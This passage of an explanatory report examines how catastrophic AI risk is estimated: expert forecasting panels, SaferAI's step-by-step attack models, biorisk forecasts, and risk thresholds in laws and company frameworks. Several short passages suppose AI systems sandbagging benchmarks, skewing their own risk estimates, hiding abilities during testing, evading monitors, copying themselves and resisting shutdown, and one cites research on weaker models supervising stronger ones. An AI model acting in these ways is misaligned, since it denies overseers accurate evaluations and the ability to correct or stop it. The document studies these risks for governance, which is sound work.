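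The study's stated purpose was to rank the risks, which requires less accuracy than testing them against a limit. But the differences are small even for a ranking, with the five worst risks averaging between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5 for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but 8th when all the experts picked their top three concerns.

### How far the definition moves the answer

The institute's later work shows how the definition affects estimates within one group of people. Since 2025, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly surveyed AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the round of May and June 2026. The medians for the deadliest outcome appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek republication of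 a Bloomberg article, and are shown below beside the tournament's.

| Harm caused by AI | By | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left (tournament, 2022) | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Over 10% of humanity dead within five years (tournament, 2022) | 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| The same (panel, 2026) | 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |
| The same (panel, 2026) | 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| The same (panel, 2026) | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
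| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage (panel, 2026) | 2050 | 62% | 70% |

For 2050, the panel experts' probability of AI causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is about 30 times their probability of it killing a tenth of humanity. For the superforecasters, the ratio is about 80. The superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher probability than the experts did, and the larger event a lower one. They seem to accept that AI will do serious damage, but they doubt that it will go on to kill hundreds of millions of people.

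The two sets of experts may hold fairly similar views, even though the Delphi study's headline figure is "over 10%" and the other study's, for 2030, is 0.3%. Experts on the other panel see a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 15%, which is close to the Delphi panel's figures for its worst risks. This comparison is rough, because the events differ and multiplying medians is a crude method.

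The two median estimates for 2100 are harder to reconcile. The tournament's AI experts gave 12%, while the panel's experts gave 5% for the same event four years later, even though AI had improved faster than expected in between. It seems unlikely that experts in the field had become so much less worried. More probably, the institute had recruited a different kind of expert.

The panel's experts also disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Differences between experts accounted for a third of the variation among the volcanologists at Yucca Mountain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel's experts gave a probability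 of 81% or more that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. If every expert were certain that 23% of panellists would say so, the average answer would still be 23%, but the chance of a majority saying so would be zero.

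### How the forecasters have done so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
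| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results are not independent, because they share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Counted as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about three. If they were independent, their four ratios could be multiplied together, giving a factor of about 65.

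Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Typical individuals in both groups did far better than members of the public but didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

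The pattern has continued with the newer panel. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute sent out its survey on 20 April 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the best result had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the experts expected over eight months.

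These misses are a good reason to distrust both groups' forecasts of how fast AI will improve. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of extreme harm, because the resolved AI questions concern what models can do, not what happens to people as a result. The panel's experts gave a median probability of 5% that a tenth of humanity will die by 2100, rising to 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030 and falling to 2% if progress is slow. Correcting for speed might therefore double the estimate, which is much less than the eightfold difference between the tournament's groups on extinction, or the more than hundredfold difference between the concerned and sceptical groups on existential catastrophe.

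The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. Giving more weight to the most accurate people, as Cooke does, would therefore not reliably raise or lower the estimate. The resolved questions are also a poor test for this purpose, because questions about high-school mathematics are very different from questions about the death of a tenth of humanity.

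More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether AI has killed that many people. The AI experts gave this a 0.35% chance by then and the superforecasters 0.01%. If it hasn't happened, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of

$$\frac{1-0.0001}{1-0.0035}\approx 1.003,$$

which is practically no evidence at all.

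## Can AI risk be estimated in parts?

One reason to estimate AI risk in parts is that researchers often need only months to test some of the steps that would lead to a disaster, whereas nobody can usefully check a forecast of human extinction by waiting. The Reactor Safety Study used event trees to estimate the risk from nuclear plants in this way. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has adapted the approach to estimate the risk from people who use AI to cause harm.

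### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat the yearly risk from one kind of attack as a product:

$$\text{expected damage}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}.$$

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is then $10 million a year. AI could raise any of the four numbers, so the method estimates each one separately.

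The analysts first define scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Their example categories allow 560 combinations, so they drop the unrealistic ones and favour attacks that were common in the past.

Analysts then break each scenario into steps that must all succeed. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but a more detailed model also leaves out more of the ways an attack could succeed. An expert asked whether a hostile state could get into a network can draw on everything they know about such cases, including methods the analysts would never have listed.

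The third step is to estimate a baseline, the harm to expect if attackers didn't use AI. The analysts work from incident records and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. To test the review, they altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, as well as the written reasons for those three, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

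Even the baseline can be very uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which builds on SaferAI's method, uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion.

In the fourth step, the analysts choose a measurable indicator of how much an AI model would help an attacker. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Researchers can run a benchmark cheaply on each new model, whereas a trial with human volunteers is expensive and its results soon go out of date.

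Experts then estimate how each benchmark score would change each factor. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to complete a particular step with a model that can reliably solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder. They make this estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, using the IDEA protocol. A scenario can have dozens of factors, so it can take a panel up to a month of part-time work.

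Finally, a computer simulates the total damage. In each run, it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that person's ranges and calculates the result. Using one expert per run avoids mixing the assumptions of people who disagree. But the program still draws each factor separately, much as Livermore's analysts did with the two numbers in the earthquake formula.

After many runs, the analysts might be able to say with 90% confidence that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. This estimate covers only average damage and doesn't show how bad an exceptional year could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably understates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses.

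### What the nine cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one model, and language models simulating experts generated estimates in large numbers.

The best AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine models. A hypothetical system that could do every task in both benchmarks raised it much further. AI did not consistently help beginners more than professionals, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the models.

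The human experts' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. The spread also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The models' estimates are therefore least certain for more capable future systems, which regulators most need to prepare for. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage.

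Some predictions can be checked. One model implies that once AI can complete every BountyBench task, extortion attacks per criminal group will rise enough for security firms to notice. If they don't, something in the model is wrong. The cause of a rise would be harder to establish, because AI and criminals' habits are both changing quickly.

### When multiplying the parts goes wrong

Suppose a disaster requires four steps, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is

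$$0.1^4=\frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

If AI doubles the chance at each of the four steps from 0.1 to 0.2, the product rises sixteenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to $0.2^4$, or 16 in 10,000. A researcher who tested only one step would have seen only a doubling.

Errors multiply too, so if each of the four estimates is too low by a factor of two, the total is too low by a factor of sixteen. Splitting a stage into smaller steps can also change the result. Someone who gives a whole stage a 50% chance might give each of its two steps 60% when asked about them separately, which multiplies to 36%.

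Shared causes can lead to much larger errors. Suppose one attacker in ten can complete all four steps and the other nine can't complete any. An expert who considers each step separately will correctly estimate that 10% of attackers can complete it. Multiplying the four estimates gives 1 in 10,000 again, but the true chance is 1 in 10, a thousand times higher.

The solution is to ask experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. In this example, that chance is 100% for every step after the first. SaferAI's method asks for these conditional probabilities, but they only help if the experts picture the unusual attacker who has got that far, rather than a typical one.

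Other connections are harder to include. For example, SaferAI's models do not account for more people attempting attacks as success becomes more likely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the number of pairs of factors that might be related rises from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, although an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others too.

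The most important shared cause might be a benchmark that understates what an AI system can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly. Every estimate based on that benchmark would then be too low.

Shared causes can also make an estimate too high. If an attacker can try two independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, at least one will work 75% of the time. But if the same defence decides the outcome on both routes, the chance that at least one works is only 50%.

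Analysts can add a "leak" term to allow for routes that nobody thought of, but SaferAI set this to zero to keep its first models simple. If the listed route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding and the unlisted ones together have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the true total is about eleven times the estimate. SaferAI's choice of scenarios also favours attacks that resemble past ones, so it could miss new kinds that AI makes possible.

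For this reason, Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. If the individual estimates are sound, a lower bound above a limit shows that the risk is too high, but one below the limit doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

### Bayesian networks

SaferAI combines its factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events depend on which others and how strongly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge when AI makes cyber risk intolerable, with phishing as its example.

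A network can combine benchmark scores, incident reports and expert judgement, and a new result in one place updates the estimates connected to it. It can also represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a single event that affects every step.

But the number of probabilities needed grows quickly. A yes-or-no event that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and an event that depends on ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply many of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it doesn't easily show defenders adapting to attackers who then adapt to them.

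### Conditional forecasts of biological risk

In biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly for the chance of a disaster under different conditions, without splitting it into steps. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median answers were as follows.

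| Condition | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include measures to stop users from bypassing an AI model's refusals, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove about 90% of the added risk.

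These answers are more useful to a government than the 0.3% alone, because they show which development would raise the risk and how much a safeguard might lower it. If these estimates are right, the safeguards would cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year. The US values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the benefit would be about $11 billion a year, which officials could compare with the cost of the safeguards.

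Conditional estimates also separate how dangerous a capability would be from when it will arrive. Forecasters have been poor at predicting the timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That error makes the 0.3% estimate out of date, but it doesn't by itself undermine the conditional estimate of 1.5%.

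Luca Righetti tried to reach a figure comparable to the survey's by modelling the steps of an attack. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), he estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15%. The estimate rose to 1.0% if AI both helped with attack plans and raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. The increase is roughly the same size in the survey and the model, although they cover different events and Righetti worked on both.

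### A test in the laboratory

A later trial tested one link between AI's abilities and biological risk. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest also had AI models from mid-2025, some with biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with forecasts from 77 people.

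| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no statistically significant difference. The percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it, so the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. But four successes would be very unlikely if the true success rate were 27%. The virologists, who knew the work best, gave the least accurate estimates.

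The trial also shows that a benchmark can be only weakly linked to harm. A model could match top virologists on a written test, yet models of the same period didn't measurably help novices with lab work. More capable models may do better, and the forecasters expected a gradual rise if the trial were repeated.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%. In their view, a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would therefore roughly double the risk.

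The original 0.3% is a problem for the 2025 study because AI had already matched the virologists by then. Anyone who accepted the earlier panel's estimate should have said about 1.5%, particularly as the new question covered a slightly broader event. The two panels had different members, and some members of the new panel may have put little trust in the written test. Even so, a regulator shouldn't assume that experts will stand by a conditional estimate once the condition is met.

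The historical record is too short to test the panel's estimates. By the $3/n$ rule, fifty years without a biological attack that kills 100,000 people puts an upper bound of 6% on the annual probability of one, far above any of the panel's medians. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the biological evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit. They produced illustrative figures for cyber attacks, but chose the values themselves instead of eliciting them from experts.

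### Language models as experts

Few people understand both AI and a field such as virology, and eliciting their estimates carefully takes a lot of their time. SaferAI therefore had a language model take on the roles of five professionals, each described in a detailed profile. The model estimated every factor in each role, and SaferAI averaged the answers.

The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attacks. Their estimates of total risk were lower and more certain, especially for highly capable AI. In other tests, their estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark and changed sensibly with stronger defences. The model's estimates of AI's effect differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks of similar skills.

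These checks show that the simulated experts are consistent, but not that they are accurate. All five profiles run on the same model and share any errors it learned in training, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Their greater certainty isn't reassuring either, since human experts usually err by being overconfident.

Some workshop participants distrusted the method, but many wanted it tested because human experts are scarce. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. A more capable model might detect how its answers would be used and skew them. For now, simulated experts seem best suited to finding the factors that most affect the total, so that human experts can focus on those.

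### Loss of control

The method is hardest to apply to loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. This harm couldn't happen without AI, so there is no baseline risk to compare against. There are also no close historical parallels to help list the ways it could happen. The system might hide its abilities during testing, which would make the benchmark scores unreliable when they mattered most.

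Harms that spread gradually through society, such as job losses, are also hard to split into a sequence of steps, and SaferAI doesn't claim that its method works for them. Anterola and colleagues didn't try to trace the harm from AI that automates AI research, because such AI could make many dangers worse. They instead proposed a limit based on how fast AI is improving.

Murray and colleagues believe their method can still extend to loss of control, which also has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Without a baseline, analysts would estimate the whole risk instead of the amount that AI adds. The workshop report recommends building several imperfect models and comparing them. If their totals differ but the same safeguard helps most in each, a government can still act on the ranking. If the rankings differ too, researchers can look for the assumption responsible.

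Those replies justify trying, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps still doesn't give a trustworthy total. A system that is able and inclined to evade its monitors is probably also able and inclined to copy itself and resist being shut down, so treating these steps as independent would make the total far too low. Leaving out other routes to harm would probably lower it further. Estimates for single steps, such as how much the danger would rise if a system could copy itself unnoticed, are more useful because evaluators can test for that ability directly.

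## Do AI laws and company policies set limits by probability?

The main AI laws and company policies define the catastrophes they cover, but they don't set a maximum acceptable probability for them. AI safety policies now usually set limits by capability. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities and decide what to do mostly by the results. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back.

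### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first state how much risk is too much, then work out which abilities would push a model past that limit. Those abilities would become its capability thresholds. It would base its decisions mainly on tests for those abilities, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

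Suppose the risk threshold is that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000. If 100 people a year would attempt one, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in a million. If 1,000 people would try, the limit falls to 1 in 10 million. Analysts then have to judge which model abilities would raise a person's chance of success by that much.

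The NRC derived its transition break size from a risk threshold in much the same way, but the panel's figures also showed how much an error in the frequencies would change the pipe size. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so a fourfold error in the estimated risk might shift a capability threshold only slightly or by several generations of models.

Stating a risk threshold still has advantages. Without one, a company setting capability thresholds may accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. It can also decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. Koessler and colleagues add that companies had mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict.

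But a fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as it did for banks that modelled their own capital needs. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people judge each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate. Because the company would still choose the assessors, Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators may need to make their own estimates.

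They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Risk thresholds could have more influence on decisions as the estimates improve, but it will be hard to tell when the estimates are good enough, because few estimates of catastrophe can be checked against outcomes.

Someone also has to choose the probability limit. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues found limits in other industries ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people, so those limits give little guidance on which one to choose for AI.

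The number also depends on how finely analysts divide the risk. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same as the three combined. An AI company that split biological risk into ten scenarios and applied the whole limit to each would accept up to ten times as much risk.

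For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase in risk that AI causes. It isn't clear whether the baseline for measuring that increase should include competitors' models. If it does, every company can argue that its own model adds little to what the others already make possible.

### Who should set the limits?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, takes a similar view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It describes risk thresholds as the most directly linked to harm but too hard to apply at present. Aviation regulators have crash records and well-understood kinds of failure, which AI lacks. Limits can also be set on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. The Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise".

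Its members benefit from that conclusion, because each company writes its own capability thresholds and usually runs the tests. That doesn't make the point about measurement wrong. The OECD blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants at a 2025 workshop also thought it would be hard to set limits for AI like those in nuclear power and aviation. The objection was that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to wait for a long accident record, but nuclear engineers could count how often individual pumps and valves failed and combine the results.

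*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
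| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were neutral on average about whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. They only moderately supported expressing thresholds as numbers, and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed.

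Schuett worked on both this survey and the 2024 proposal, and the survey's questions covered how to use thresholds but not whether to use them. Even so, the experts supported the proposal's main recommendation, using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, less than they supported letting risk thresholds inform release decisions directly. People from the private sector, whose employers might have to do the work, were neutral on average (−0.08) about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, while everyone else averaged 0.70.

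Schuett and colleagues also report a public consultation with 45 participants, 13 of whom discussed risk thresholds. One complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

### What the laws require

Europe has the closest thing to a probability requirement. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chairs assumed that its safety chapter would concern only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission could enforce the Act's obligations for these models from 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

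Under the code, a company must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as a large cyberattack. It can give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or just write "moderate", or "unlikely" with "high" impact. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance, because companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. The code does improve what companies must think about, but it attaches no percentages to "unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale covers anything up to 33%.

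The company must also define measurable tiers for each risk based on the model's capabilities, and may add risk estimates. It decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. It then adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The EU's AI Office receives a detailed justification and can challenge the reasoning, but it has no common numerical limit to apply to every company.

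Elicited probabilities could be useful in two other parts of the code. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next tier, and they may give a probability distribution and draw on surveys and joint forecasts. Those forecasts can be checked within a few years, and the record so far suggests that many will put the date too late. The safety margin must also allow for the limits of the company's assessments, and the European Commission gives "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. To account for that accuracy, a company would have to score its own predictions, much as Cooke does with his experts.

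American state AI laws define harm with numbers but describe its probability only in words. California's SB 53 covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to Anterola and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. Illinois also defines catastrophe by the number of deaths and the dollar amount of damage.

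In California the risk must be "foreseeable and material". A company and the state could agree that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing such an incident and still disagree about whether that risk is material. Large developers must publish a safety framework with thresholds they choose themselves. Anterola and colleagues note that the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework but not for falling short of a shared standard.

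In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Even the original bill would have left courts to decide how probable a harm must be for the risk to be unreasonable.

### What the companies' ratings rest on

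The companies' frameworks are hard to compare even for a single danger. Anterola and colleagues describe how three of the frameworks treat cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two capability thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of useful security flaws. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks, though the company still tests its models for that capability.

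Google DeepMind comes closest to a risk threshold. Its September 2025 framework applies when a model gives enough help with cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so the wording implies a calculation, but the framework doesn't give an amount.

OpenAI also defines the severe harm it wants to prevent as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold is far lower, at 50 people or $1 billion, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under state law without posing a risk of severe harm by OpenAI's definition.

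Anterola and colleagues tried to express such wording in dollars. Under their central assumptions, to keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year, a company whose model can carry out a whole network attack would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows. This implies that a public release would cause about $67 billion in extra damage a year. The researchers chose the assumptions themselves, and California's $1 billion refers to one incident, not a year's total.

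They also propose a limit that doesn't depend on this calculation. A model would trigger safeguards if it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and the lower confidence bound on its success rate was above zero. With their statistical method, a single success puts the bound above zero, so more attempts make a model more likely to reach the limit. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. They would therefore fix the number of attempts in advance. Testers can measure the probability that an attack works in a simulation, but estimating the probability of harm from it still takes judgement.

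Some company ratings do concern risk itself. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that misaligned actions by its Claude Opus 4 model would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company rated this risk very low but not negligible, and gave no percentage. It based the rating on tests that had found no consistent harmful goals, doubts that the model could hide such goals, and the company's monitoring. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall rating but criticised parts of the argument.

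Outside reviewers of this kind can find a weak argument or a test the company should have run, but they can't establish whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The two reviewers of a report may even endorse the same words with different numbers in mind. Anthropic could reduce this ambiguity by publishing a probability range for the rating, as the IPCC does for its terms.

At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders, who decide with a board committee overseeing them. Government institutes and independent testers also examine some models before release, but they mostly check abilities and safeguards.

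In close cases, companies have sometimes avoided the question of probability. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons. OpenAI did something similar with an agent in July 2025. This resembles the sensible approach at Yucca Mountain, where doubt about the limit led to more analysis. It works as long as the safeguards are affordable, but a company will find it harder to err on the side of safety if that means stopping.

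### Russell's yearly limit on extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants governments to set a maximum yearly risk of human extinction from AI and make companies show that they stay below it. His example is one in 100 million a year, because he thinks extinction should be much less likely than a reactor meltdown.

No accident record could show that AI meets this limit, because by the $3/n$ rule that would take 300 million years without an extinction. Expert estimates could only show that AI exceeds it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were the less worried group, gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or roughly 5,000 times the limit. That estimate covers all AI, but a regulator would have to divide the limit among companies. If ten companies each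 released five models a year, an equal split would allow each release a risk of 1 in 5 billion.

A company might instead use the failure rates of its safeguards to argue that the risk is low. Four safeguards that each fail once in 100 times would all fail together once in 100 million, but only if they fail independently. If one hidden flaw has a 1-in-10,000 chance of defeating all four, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 10,000. Testers would struggle to rule out such a flaw, particularly in a system that might behave differently during testing.

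Russell wants developers to build AI that they can mathematically prove is safe. Nobody can do this for today's large models, and a proof would hold only if its assumptions about people and the world were right. For now, then, his limit would effectively ban the systems it covered, whether it were set at one in a million or one in 100 million, so the exact number matters less in his proposal than who has to supply the proof. He accepts the ban because he thinks a company that can't show its product is safe shouldn't be allowed to sell it.

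### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged AI companies in 2025 to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Physicists compared the energy such a reaction would release with the energy it would lose, and found that the losses were always greater.

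In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had been willing to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who did much of the early work, denied that there had ever been such a probability and said the physics ruled the reaction out. The example Tegmark uses as a model for calculating a probability was therefore probably a physical argument to which someone later attached a number.

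Physical arguments can also be incomplete. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. They had far better equations for the bomb than anyone has for the behaviour of an AI system.

Tegmark and three colleagues have at least shown what a calculation might look like. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), they had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. They used the results to estimate how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger. Chess players use the Elo scale to compare strength, and a 400-point gap means the stronger player wins about ten games in eleven. The estimates were 52% for the debate game and between 9% and 14% for the other three.

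Companies could collect this kind of evidence quickly and repeat the tests on every new model. Meeting Compton's supposed limit would take about a million supervised runs without a failure, which is a lot but possible for a computer. Showing that the runs resemble the real situation is harder. The estimated success rate differs more than fivefold between games, and nobody knows which game, if any, is most like supervising a system that could do real damage. A failure in a game also isn't the same as a permanent loss of control, since people might notice the problem and recover. For now, the results are better suited to comparing methods of supervision than to checking whether a company meets a limit.

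### Likelihood bands for planning

The British government uses expert probabilities for rare disasters in its National Risk Register, but it doesn't use them to forbid anything. For each danger, officials describe a reasonable worst case. Experts inside and outside government then help to judge how likely it is within five years, or within two years for a deliberate attack. The register places this likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The 2023 edition put a pandemic in the 5–25% band and rated its impact as catastrophic.

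Experts can disagree considerably and still choose the same band. Estimates of 6%, 10% and 20% for the chance of a pandemic would all fall in one band, and emergency planners would probably make the same preparations for all three. But the lowest band includes risks of both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, so it would be useless for checking a limit like Russell's.

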